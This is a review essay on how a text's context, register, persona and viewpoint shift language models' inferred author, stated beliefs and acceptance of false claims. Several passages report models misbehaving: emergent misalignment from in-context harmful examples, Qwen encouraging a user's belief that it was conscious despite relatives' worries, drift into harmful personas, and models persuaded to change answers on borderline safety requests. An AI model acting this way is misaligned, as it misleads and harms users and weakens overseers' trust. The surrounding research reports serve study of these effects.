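Here o(c|x) is the odds of persona c given context x, m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples. The rest are constants estimated from the data: a is the effect of steering, b is the log odds of the persona at the start, γ is the weight of the examples, and α reduces the effect of later examples. The researchers call these odds the model's belief in the persona, meaning its belief about which character to produce. The odds don't measure whether the model treats the character's opinions as true.

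The worked example is a special case of this equation, with no steering, b = log(1/9), γ = log 1.5 and α = 0. A positive α relaxes the assumption of independence by making the hundredth example add less than the first. Converting the odds to a probability gives an S-shaped curve. The persona's probability changes little over the first few examples, then rises quickly, then levels off near its maximum.

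Llama's answers followed such a curve. Steering towards the persona shifted the curve so that the model needed fewer examples, and steering away from it meant the model needed more. The effects of examples and steering add up on the log scale, so when a model is near the steep part of the curve, a few more examples or a little more steering can change its behaviour abruptly. According to the equation, the persona becomes more likely than not at N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)). In the worked example this is 5.4, so the enthusiast becomes the more likely author at the sixth sentence.

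At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the equation's predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and its predicted switch points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. But the equation needs data on a persona before it can make predictions, so it can't be used to predict how many examples a new one would take. The pattern also didn't hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

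A good fit doesn't show that the model is inferring an author. Bigelow and colleagues got similar results when they had the model label financial news as positive, neutral or negative with the labels' meanings swapped. That task involves no character, so the same curve may describe how a model picks up almost any consistent pattern.

The design also skips the difficult step for documents, which is getting the model to treat the document's speaker as itself. The prompts were chats in which the assistant's own turns contained the persona's answers, so the assistant and the persona were the same speaker from the start. A leaflet that a user pastes into a chat comes from a separate speaker. And the answers were only yes or no, which carries hardly any voice, so the effect came from the persona's opinions.

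In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tracked the same kind of shift inside a model. They listed statements by one persona, ended the list with "Another statement about myself:" and recorded the model's activity at that point. They then expressed that activity as a weighted mix of the typical activity for each of three personas, which they had worked out from other statements. With no statements in the prompt, each persona had a weight of one third. With 128 statements, the persona that made them had a weight of 0.95.

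The weights must add up to one across three personas, so this method can't show whether the assistant's own persona is still active alongside them. Yan and colleagues call the result qualitative evidence because nobody knows the correct weights for a real language model. They could calculate the correct probabilities for small models trained on simple data such as dice rolls, and in those models the weights tracked the probabilities closely. Setting the weights by hand also changed the small models' predictions as expected, but Yan and colleagues have not yet run this test on a real language model.

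In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues filled prompts with harmful answers on one narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, and found that some models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The persona hypothesis predicts this, because someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about other subjects too.

But advice is bad because of its content, whatever voice it is written in. Like the yes or no answers, the examples express opinions, so the results can't isolate the effect of voice. To test that, researchers could fill a prompt with a hundred enthusiastic answers about undisputed matters, such as train times, and then ask about a herbal remedy.

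### Persona drift

A model can also leave its usual persona in an ordinary conversation, without any examples of another one, which researchers call persona drift. To measure it, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and bards, and recorded each model's average internal activity in each role. For each model, they subtracted the average across all the characters from the average for its normal behaviour. This gave them a direction in the model's activity, the Assistant Axis, that they can use to score how assistant-like any reply is.

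One model, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version, whose activity on the same texts varied between characters along nearly the same main directions as the assistant version's. Models therefore seem to learn to represent different characters by predicting text, before assistant training, which fits the author-inference argument.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their assistant persona when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI and self-awareness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift may therefore be mostly a reaction to that latest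 message. In one conversation, a model playing a shady information broker returned to its normal range after a series of practical questions.

In some of the messages that led to drift, users asked for a specific authorial voice, such as a passage that felt rougher and more ironic. Requests to edit and refine a text kept the model in its assistant persona. This is the closest the study comes to linking voice and persona, but the users asked for the voice openly, and nobody checked whether the model's opinions had changed.

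Steering gives better evidence of a common cause. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity away from the assistant end of the axis, that single change altered the models' style in some cases and their statements about themselves in others. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

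The researchers also did the reverse by keeping the activity from falling below a floor on the axis. In one conversation, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that the model was conscious, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the floor, Qwen hedged and didn't encourage the belief. Since the messages were identical, the persona must have affected how much the model agreed with the user.

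Across prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, the floor cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. Distance from the assistant doesn't fully explain harmful replies. Qwen moved about as far from the assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful replies as the demon. The study's models were much less capable than frontier models, and its users were simulated.

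Models may drift more during coding than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organisations and found it in many of them, to widely varying degrees. Compacting the context, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely restored the assistant's register. The drift mainly affected behaviour that depends on identity and register, so a model may lose the assistant's manner over a long session while its opinions on other matters stay much the same.

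### Mistaking register for identity

All of this assumes that the model infers the right author. In Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models had to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was formal and hedged. He called happiness a concept with "numerous interpretations" and wrote that he was unsure whether he was happy. The 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey season tickets.

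DeepSeek V4 attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials, and GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 did so in 81%. They seem to have treated formality as a sign of age, when the boy was probably writing formally for a teacher. Claude Fable 5 correctly attributed the answer to him in 33 of 36 trials. But when the models had to estimate his age without a list of options, even Claude came within three years only 26% of the time.

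Information about the setting also affected accuracy. Telling Claude that the answers came from a community-college biology exam cut its accuracy across the three texts from 94% to 69%. Reminding GPT-5.6 Sol that people adapt their writing to their readers raised its accuracy from 63% to 84%. Lee used only three texts and chose them because they contradict the stereotype, so the error rates don't show how often models misjudge writers in general. The models were also asked to guess, and may not make such guesses when they only summarise a text.

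If a model infers the author from register in this way, the opinions that come with a voice will be those of a stereotypical author. The model could mistake a quack who writes in the style of a discharge note for a doctor, and might then supply a doctor's other opinions or give the claims a doctor's credibility. It could also mistake a pharmacist for a quack because of a chirpy leaflet.

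## Does the wording of a claim change whether models accept it?

If a model infers who wrote a text from its register, it should accept a false claim more readily in some wordings than in others. Tests with single sentences show clear differences in acceptance between wordings. But when researchers restyle a text and try to keep its claims the same, models' verdicts change little or in no consistent direction.

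### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from a large set of trivia questions. They replaced each true answer with a false one of the same kind, such as London, and used templates to express each falsehood in 19 ways. The resulting test, EoBench (EoB stands for "expression of belief"), has 65,778 items.

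A model read one of these sentences and answered yes or no to whether Paris is the capital of France. In a separate prompt, it read the same sentence and answered whether London is. Du and colleagues counted the model as following the context only if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and as following its memory only if it did the opposite. The second question is needed because some models tend to answer no to everything. They also asked both questions without the false sentence and dropped every item on which the model didn't already know the truth.

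Each model's score is its context-following rate, C / (C + M), where C and M count the items on which it followed the context and its memory. A high rate doesn't always mean that the model often accepted the falsehoods, because the rate excludes items on which it gave the same answer to both questions. Suppose a model knows 100 of the facts. After a formal falsehood, it follows the context on 45, follows its memory on 30 and gives the same answer to both questions on 25, so its rate is 45 / 75, or 60%. If a hedged falsehood produced counts of 12, 8 and 80, the rate would also be 60%, although the model would have accepted far fewer falsehoods.

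The researchers tested 18 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They excluded two that knew fewer than a tenth of the facts. For the other 16, they ranked the 19 forms by context-following rate. Ten forms had average ranks that differed clearly from what random shuffling would produce.

| Form | Example | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | Higher |
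| Imperative | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | Higher |
| Formal | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." | Higher |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | Higher |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | Higher |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France!" | Higher |
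| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." | Lower |
| Belief report | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Lower |
| Weak certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Lower |
| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Lower |

The other nine forms, which include plain statements, confident ones ("definitely"), slang, sarcasm and poetic language, didn't differ reliably from a random ranking.

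Much of this ranking reflects meaning rather than voice. None of the four forms that lowered acceptance asserts that London is the capital. A statement that my brother believes it, for example, is about my brother, so a model is right to give it less weight. Two of the forms that raised acceptance may also have done so without changing what the model believes. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", the speaker has asked the model to play along, so yes is a reasonable answer to the question about London. "Remember that" is an instruction, and a model may comply with it without being persuaded.

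The seven tones are a better test of voice. Three of them raised acceptance: a parent's baby talk, official prose and an angry outburst. These have little in common, so models in this test didn't simply accept whatever sounded most learned. The first two may have worked because adults who teach children, like officials, usually state settled facts, so the model infers that the speaker is reliable. The templates could also be responsible. In one child-directed example, the speaker asks where the French king lives and then answers "That's right, in London!", which confirms the falsehood as well as stating it, and the emotional example is partly a command.

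### Size and fine-tuning

Among the Llama and Gemma models, larger ones generally accepted fewer of the false sentences. The tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters accepted nearly all of them. Each model was tested only on facts it had learned, so the facts differed between models, but this probably doesn't explain the trend. Larger models have learned more of the obscure facts, which should be easier to override. The tuned Qwen models accepted false sentences at high rates at every size, except when the sentences varied the source of the information.

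In some model families, the differences between groups of wordings also grew with model size. A larger model may therefore be less likely to accept false claims overall but more sensitive to how a claim is worded.

Base models mostly followed the false sentences at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions did. Qwen3 8B was the main exception, with a rate about 18 points higher after tuning. Base models may follow the context more because they tend to answer as whoever wrote the text they have just read. Du and colleagues instead suggest that tuning reduces context-following by teaching models to attend to instructions in the context, but such training seems more likely to increase it.

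EoBench provides little evidence about long documents or the strongest current models. Its template sentences convey very little voice, and some are odd. In the published examples, "If Berlin is the capital of Germany" introduces claims about the tallest mountain and the author of Harry Potter. Every claim in the test is false, so it can't show whether a wording makes models more credulous or just more willing to accept any claim, true or false. The facts are also uncontested, unlike those described in politically loaded terms or spun medical abstracts.

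### Hedged and polished claims

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* tested 11 open models on both true and false claims and found a different result for hedging. The models checked sentences from scientific papers against a table or figure. Each sentence was paired once with its real evidence and once with an altered version that contradicted it, so the same wording was tested as both a true and a false claim. Another model had rewritten the sentences for purposes such as matching a conference's style, impressing reviewers or sounding more cautious.

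Accuracy mostly stayed the same. To detect smaller effects, the researchers ran each check ten times and measured the share of runs in which the model called the claim supported. Academic styling barely changed this share. Rewriting a true claim to impress reviewers made six of the 11 models less likely to accept it, by up to 6.5 percentage points. Cautious rewriting made all 11 more likely to accept both true and false claims, by about 2 to 9 points.

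In EoBench, by contrast, "might be" lowered acceptance. The two results are compatible because hedging affects the evidence differently in each test. The EoBench sentence is the only support for its claim, so a hedge weakens that support by showing that the speaker is unsure. In the scientific test, the model has separate evidence, and "roughly 13%" fits more tables than "13%" does. This can't be the whole explanation, since the effect remained after the researchers removed rewrites that hedged a number or a comparison. But their filter couldn't catch every change of meaning, and human annotators judged only 82% of a sample of rewrites to be consistent with the original.

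### Restyled news

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four leading models of early 2026 whole articles from GossipCop, a collection of true and false celebrity stories. The models had to label each article real or fake from its text alone. Two of them wrongly labeled true entertainment stories fake much more often than they did true hard news (reports on public affairs such as crime and politics).

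To test whether the gossipy style was the cause, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the real entertainment stories as hard news and gave both versions to all four models.

| Model | Real entertainment news called fake | Real hard news called fake | Of the 50 originals, called fake | Of the 50 rewrites, called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11 | 16 |
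| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0 | 1 |

The models did not accept more of the articles after they were rewritten in a sober style, as they should have if style caused the distrust. DeepSeek accepted three articles that it had rejected and rejected three that it had accepted. GPT-5.2 accepted two that it had rejected and rejected seven that it had accepted. It labelled a report on legal filings involving the Kardashian family as fake in both styles.

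These figures are weak evidence that style has no effect. The rewrites were 40% shorter on average and kept only about half of the names, and a story with fewer details gives a model less reason to believe it. That loss could have cancelled out a benefit from the new style. Verdicts were also unstable. When Lai resubmitted 249 real stories that DeepSeek had called fake, with the same prompt and the setting meant to minimise randomness, 94 (38%) got a different label. At that rate, about two of DeepSeek's five original errors would have disappeared without any rewriting.

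The models' stated reasons suggest that subject matter was part of the problem. Lai sorted 85 of the errors by the explanation the model gave. In about two fifths, the model treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify, and a change of style would not make such claims easier to check. In about a third, with some overlap, it distrusted entertainment journalism as a genre.

Changing the model's own role worked better for DeepSeek. When the prompt described DeepSeek as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, it corrected 77 of 155 errors and still caught about as many fake stories as before. In a small trial with the same role, GPT-5.2 corrected only 3 of its 33 errors and made seven new ones.

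Style can matter more when someone is trying to deceive. Lai cites a 2023 experiment in which language models rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets. The rewriting cut the scores of leading fake-news detectors by up to 38%.

### Relevance and style

Style also had little effect on earlier models' choices between web pages. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web passages that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one passage for each side and asked for a yes or no. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer matched the passage's.

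The researchers then had a model edit the passages. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should affect neither style nor relevance. Compared with this control, rewriting a passage in objective or technical language, or adding scientific references, generally made no difference or lowered the passage's win rate. Adding an opening line that stated which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. Because people consider references and a neutral tone when they judge websites, Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied too heavily on relevance.

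The prompt told the models to use only the passages, so a win shows which passage a model followed, not what it would have said about aspartame without them. The models also couldn't report their own preferences, since their ratings of how convincing a single passage was had little to do with its win rate. All five models are now obsolete, but the newer tests on scientific claims and celebrity news also found no general advantage for a more serious style.

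### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

The Mount Sinai study, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, seems to show the opposite. According to Reuters, models accepted false medical claims about 32% of the time overall, but almost 47% of the time when the claims appeared in hospital discharge notes and only 9% when they appeared in Reddit posts. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted a note's advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

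The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the claims and the voice both differed. Doctors and journalists have probably debunked the Reddit health myths many times in the models' training data, but nobody had debunked a recommendation that the researchers invented for one patient's note.

The surrounding text also differed, since each note placed the false recommendation among accurate statements. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama 3 predicts that true statements will appear near other true ones. The accurate lines could therefore make models more likely to accept the cold milk recommendation, whatever style the lines are written in.

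The study's third set of texts is also evidence that models don't simply favor clinical writing. Physicians wrote 300 short clinical scenarios containing false claims, and the models accepted relatively few of those claims. The scenarios may, however, have read less like hospital records than the notes did.

Even if the claims had been the same, the clinical register might have raised acceptance only by suggesting that a doctor wrote the note. Some of the study's prompts partly test this by stating that a doctor supported the claim. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical evidence, reports that this raised acceptance only from 32% to 35%. Part of that rise may come from how the question was worded. The question in a sample neutral prompt is whether a recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the question in the sample with the doctor's endorsement is whether it is correct.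 A model that tends to answer yes would reject the claim in the first case and accept it in the second.

Most of the other kinds of persuasion in the study, including appeals to emotion and popularity, made models less likely to accept a claim. In EoBench, however, emotional appeals made models more likely to accept one. In the medical prompts, the researchers asked models to look for errors, and they also asked whether the text contained a logical fallacy. A model looking for faults may treat emotional language as a warning sign. If so, the effect of a claim's wording depends partly on what the user asks the model to do with it.

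There is better evidence that the source matters on its own. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed style from the comparison in *Whose Facts Win?* by putting all the information in tables. They showed 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or organisation that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. Without source labels, a model had no good reason to prefer either table. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. For example, if a model gave one date a 50% probability without labels and 65% when a government agency was the source, the label's effect was 15 percentage points.

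Models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, even though all the tables looked alike. A model can therefore favour an official source even without official prose.

Repetition easily overrode this preference. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice and the government's once, all 13 models favoured the social media version. The second copy added no evidence, but it shifted the probabilities by about 30 points on average. Naming a second user as a source for a single table, which did add evidence, shifted them by only about 6 points. Hospital notes and sales leaflets both often repeat advice, so an experiment on voice would need to keep the amount of repetition constant.

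The assumed source is a better explanation for the hospital notes than register alone. It has an effect even when style is absent, while academic and hard-news styling had little consistent effect when researchers tried to hold the facts constant. Differences between the claims may still account for much of the gap between 47% and 9%. To separate these causes, researchers could write the advice about cold milk in both clinical and casual prose, and label each version once as a hospital note and once as a Reddit post. If acceptance changed when only the label changed, the source would be responsible, and any change when only the prose changed would be an effect of register.

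None of these experiments measured whether a model copied the wording it read, but they show that wording can have an effect without copying. The models in EoBench answered with a single word, so they couldn't write in the voice of a parent or an official before accepting that London is the capital of France.

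## Do documents with a viewpoint shift the model's stated views?

After reading a long text with a strong viewpoint, models change some of their answers to political questions. The largest changes are too big to be due to chance, but many of the smaller ones may be. The experiments also don't show whether the text's voice contributes to the changes, because political books with opposing views differ in their arguments as well as their voice.

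### Reading a political book

In the reading part of their study, Geng and colleagues gave six models 14 political works, one at a time, and cut each text off at 80,000 words. They classed seven works as conservative, including Machiavelli's *The Prince* and *Mandate for Leadership*, a policy plan for the US government. The seven progressive works included Marx's *Capital* and a 2010 speech by the US senator Bernie Sanders. Before and after reading, each model chose to support or oppose each of 51 policies, such as stricter gun control, rent control and a ban on TikTok.

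The researchers also compared the models' actions before and after they read each work. In one task, a model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant whose documents were missing. Another model then judged which political position the decision implied. In a separate condition, the models researched each work on the web instead of reading it.

| Model | Stated beliefs changed after reading | Stated beliefs changed after web research | Actions changed after reading | Actions changed after web research |
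|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

These averages are approximate, since some don't match the paper's own results for each book. For example, GPT-5's stated beliefs changed by an average of 10.4% across the 14 works, not 13.5%.

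Web research changed stated beliefs less than reading did in all six models. Grok changed 51.0% of its answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership* but only 15.7% after researching it. Geng and colleagues explain that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and write short summaries, partly because of copyright limits, so the model reads much less of the book. A web search probably also turns up the book's critics.

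To test the effect of length, the researchers gave four of the models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of four works. More text generally led to more changed answers for the two conservative works, but for the two progressive works any change usually came early and further reading added little. The researchers chose works that had already produced visible changes, so the pattern may not hold for other books. The conservative result fits the Bayesian account, in which each sentence adds evidence about the author, but a longer extract also contains more arguments, which could explain the result too.

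### How much of the change is chance?

A model can answer the same question differently the second time even if it hasn't read a book in between. Geng and colleagues don't report a control that asks all 51 questions twice, with either nothing or a neutral text of the same length in between. They tested whether the average share of changed answers was above zero, but a share can't be negative, so even a few random changes in each run could produce a statistically significant result.

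In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of the research for a wider audience, Geng argues that p-values below 0.05 show the shifts to be systematic and not noise. Those p-values don't support that conclusion, because they come from comparing the shifts with zero and not with a control in which the model reads nothing new. A model's answers can drift even without new reading. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 conference paper, they did so in the early rounds when a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly.

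The direction of the changes is weaker evidence of the book's influence than it seems. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 11 of the 51 questions and progressive answers to the other 40. If one answer in ten changed at random, about four would go from progressive to conservative and only about one the other way. The model would then appear to have moved to the right even if the book had no effect.

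The results for individual books can partly replace the missing control. If chance alone changed a fifth of a model's answers, about a fifth or more should change after every book. The smallest share of a model's answers that changed after any book is therefore a rough upper limit on the share that changes by chance.

| Model | Smallest change in stated beliefs | Largest change in stated beliefs |
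|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.0% (Burke, Rawls and Sen) | 31.4% (*Mandate for Leadership*) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.9% (Habermas) | 43.2% (Scruton) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% (Oakeshott) | 33.3% (Kirk) |
| Grok 4 | 13.7% (de Beauvoir) | 51.0% (Scruton and *Mandate for Leadership*) |

Chance can't plausibly explain the largest changes, all of which followed conservative works. The effect of the progressive works is much less certain. After *Capital*, Grok changed its choice on 14 of 51 policies (27.5%). But on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, with movement away from the model's original side counted as positive, the average movement was −0.1 points. If the 14 changes reflected real shifts in its views, they should have raised that average, unless Grok's other answers moved just as far in the opposite direction. After Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, the average movement was 54.7 points.

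Geng and colleagues suggest that conservative works had more effect because the models started out mostly progressive and so had more room to move toward conservative views. This is plausible. If so, the progressive works could have reinforced the models' existing opinions without changing many of their choices.

Changes in actions are harder to trust. Gemini's actions changed in 23.1% to 33.3% of tasks after each of the 14 works, roughly what chance would produce. Grok's results look more like a real effect, because its actions changed in 10.3% to 23.1% of tasks after progressive works but in 59.0% to 70.3% after four of the conservative ones.

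### What in the book causes the change?

Geng and colleagues tested whether models were responding to what a book says about a policy. For six works and ten policies, they used a program that scores similarity of meaning to find the sentences closest to each policy, then replaced up to 200 of them with a note that the content had been redacted. Grok changed its answer in 90.0% of cases both when it was given the complete conservative texts and when the 200 most relevant sentences were redacted.

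They conclude that the text's broader framing changes the model's stated views more than specific information about a policy does. This fits the idea that the model infers an author from the text, since a model that identifies the author as conservative can predict that author's opinion of gun control without reading anything about guns.

The reverse test, which gave the model only the most relevant sentences, fits the researchers' conclusion less well. They report that this failed to produce the same degree of change, but with the conservative works, ten such sentences changed 76.7% of Grok's answers and 50 changed 90.0%. The most relevant sentences and the rest of the book each seem able to shift answers on their own. The ten policies were probably also easy to shift, because Grok never changed more than 51.0% of its answers on the full survey.

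Even a perfect version of this test couldn't isolate the effect of voice, because a long book with 200 sentences removed still has its author's voice and most of its author's opinions. Separating the two would require rewriting Kirk's book in the voice of a progressive pamphlet, or rewriting a neutral textbook in Kirk's voice.

The model's own summaries are another possible cause. The researchers prompted the model to summarise parts of the text that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so when it answered the survey questions, its context included its own, probably sympathetic, account of the book. If writing in a voice makes a model more likely to endorse the opinions that go with it, writing these summaries could have shifted its answers. The researchers didn't score the summaries for style or repeat the test without them.

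### Debate and persuasion

Models changed more answers when another model argued with them. In the debate condition, two models with opposing answers to a question tried to convince each other. In the persuasion condition, one model used an assigned technique over ten rounds. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after debate and up to 72.7% after persuasion. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and up to 29.3%.

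These numbers aren't directly comparable with those for reading. The questions were moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests instead of policies, and the researchers chose safety requests that one model complied with and the other refused. Many of these requests may have been close calls, where a model's answer is easier to change than a settled opinion on the death penalty.

The persuasion techniques test voice indirectly, since a case built on facts and data should sound very different from one that tells the stories of vulnerable people. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers after the factual approach and 65.7% after the empathetic one. Claude changed 27.2% and 29.3%, respectively, and GPT-OSS-120B changed 24.4% after both. Technique had a statistically significant effect on the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude, but the difference between the two models was much larger. The techniques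 also changed the arguments, so voice alone might matter even less than these results suggest, or a weaker argument might have hidden its effect.

GPT-5 and Claude mostly changed their stated beliefs in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test could therefore miss much of the effect on behaviour.

### Retrieved articles about COVID-19

Two studies measured similarity of vocabulary and similarity of meaning separately in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and places them in the model's context. The first, *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues, 2026), used about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19 published between 2020 and 2022. About a tenth of them promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine.

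The researchers looked for viewpoints in patterns of vocabulary. They identified words that were unusually common in one group of articles compared with the other, then paired them with words that often appeared within four words of them. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding things that vary together, to see which pairs tended to occur in the same articles. This produced several dimensions. A linguist read the most extreme articles at each end of each dimension and described what they had in common.

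Salari and colleagues used three of these dimensions. One runs from "Disputed Treatments", whose articles recommend drugs such as hydroxychloroquine, to "Broad Focus", whose articles discuss the pandemic's effects on mental health. The two ends differ in subject at least as much as in viewpoint, and the researchers acknowledge that opposite ends of a dimension need not represent opposite ideologies.

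Four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then answered questions related to each end, with and without passages from that end's articles. For each end, the researchers joined all the answers into one text. They converted this text and the reference articles into two lists of numbers, a and b, and calculated their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. To compare vocabulary, they based the numbers on how often each word appears, adjusted for how distinctive it is. To compare meaning, they used a separate language model to produce the numbers, so a paraphrase can score highly without sharing many words.

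| End of a dimension | Vocabulary, without and with retrieval | Meaning, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed Treatments | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.80, 0.87 |
| Broad Focus | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.83 |
| Research Ethics | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| Comparative Treatment Analysis | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.84 |
| Statistical Rigor | 0.76, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.88 |
| Dissemination of Science | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.75, 0.76 |

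Averaged across models, the two scores rose together at four of the six ends and hardly moved at the other two. This doesn't show that the models' opinions moved with their voice, because neither score measures opinion. An article that recommends hydroxychloroquine and an answer that rejects it will share many words and much of their subject matter.

The paper's similarity score is a poor guide to whether a model has adopted the position in a set of articles, because the score can fall when the model switches to that position. Without retrieval, Gemini's answers to the questions on disputed treatments scored 0.81 for similarity of meaning to articles recommending the drugs. Yet in its published answer to one of those questions, Gemini firmly rejected hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment. When the prompt described the ideology and told Gemini to reflect it, the model endorsed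 the combination, but the similarity score for its answers fell to 0.75. These scores cover several questions, though, and the examples come from only one.

The instructions also differed between conditions. Models were instructed to draw on their prior knowledge when they had no retrieved articles, and to "use only the external knowledge present in the retrieved context" when they did. A model that repeated the articles' claims was therefore following instructions, so its agreement is weak evidence that the passages changed its views. The prompt that described an ideology and requested an answer in line with it tests instruction-following even more directly.

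The second study, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the most probable token. When the prompt described the ideology, similarity to the articles peaked at a temperature of 0.5. With the ordinary retrieval prompt, it kept rising up to 0.9, the highest temperature tested. The abstract reports the greatest similarity at moderate temperatures, which matches only the first result.

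Temperature had only a small effect. For Qwen, whose answers were closest to the articles, similarity of meaning stayed between about 0.85 and 0.864 at all five temperatures when the prompt described the ideology. With that prompt, retrieval-based answers also grew from about 260 to 269 tokens as the temperature rose, which gave them slightly more room to overlap with the articles. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion.

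Salari and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini to stay strictly neutral and not to adopt the ideology described in the prompt. This reduced overlap in vocabulary the most and overlap in meaning the least. The model may have dropped more of the articles' wording than of their position. But a neutral answer about hydroxychloroquine still shares the articles' topic, which keeps the meaning score high. The researchers accept that similarity scores may not be enough and that people may need to judge the answers.

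### Loaded words

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured political stance directly, and changed a few words instead of a whole document. Their test, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They ran it on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three closed ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

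The researchers wrote two versions of each policy question, each using the terms one side prefers. For the question of whether the UK should give Ukraine military assistance, one version used "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", while the other used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The models either chose a point on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which three other models scored on the same scale. In a check of 200 written answers, the median of these three scores correlated at 0.85 with human ratings.

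Across all ten models, stance shifted by an average of 0.74 points between the two versions, in the direction of the terms used. The researchers also counted reversals, where the two answers fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint.

| Models | Average difference from terms | Reversals, multiple choice | Reversals, written answers | Reversals overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 0.88 points | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
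| Three closed | 0.41 points | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while the other two did so in at most 0.9%. The rates for written answers depend on the judge. With Llama 4 Scout as the only judge, the open-weight rate was 20.5% instead of 9.8%.

Unlike Geng and colleagues, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each prompt five times to measure how much answers vary by chance. In the multiple-choice test of terms, repeated answers to the same prompt crossed the midpoint for 0% to 10.9% of prompts, depending on the model. Among written answers, at most 1.0% of pairs reversed against the expected direction. Chance should produce reversals in both directions, so it can't explain the pattern.

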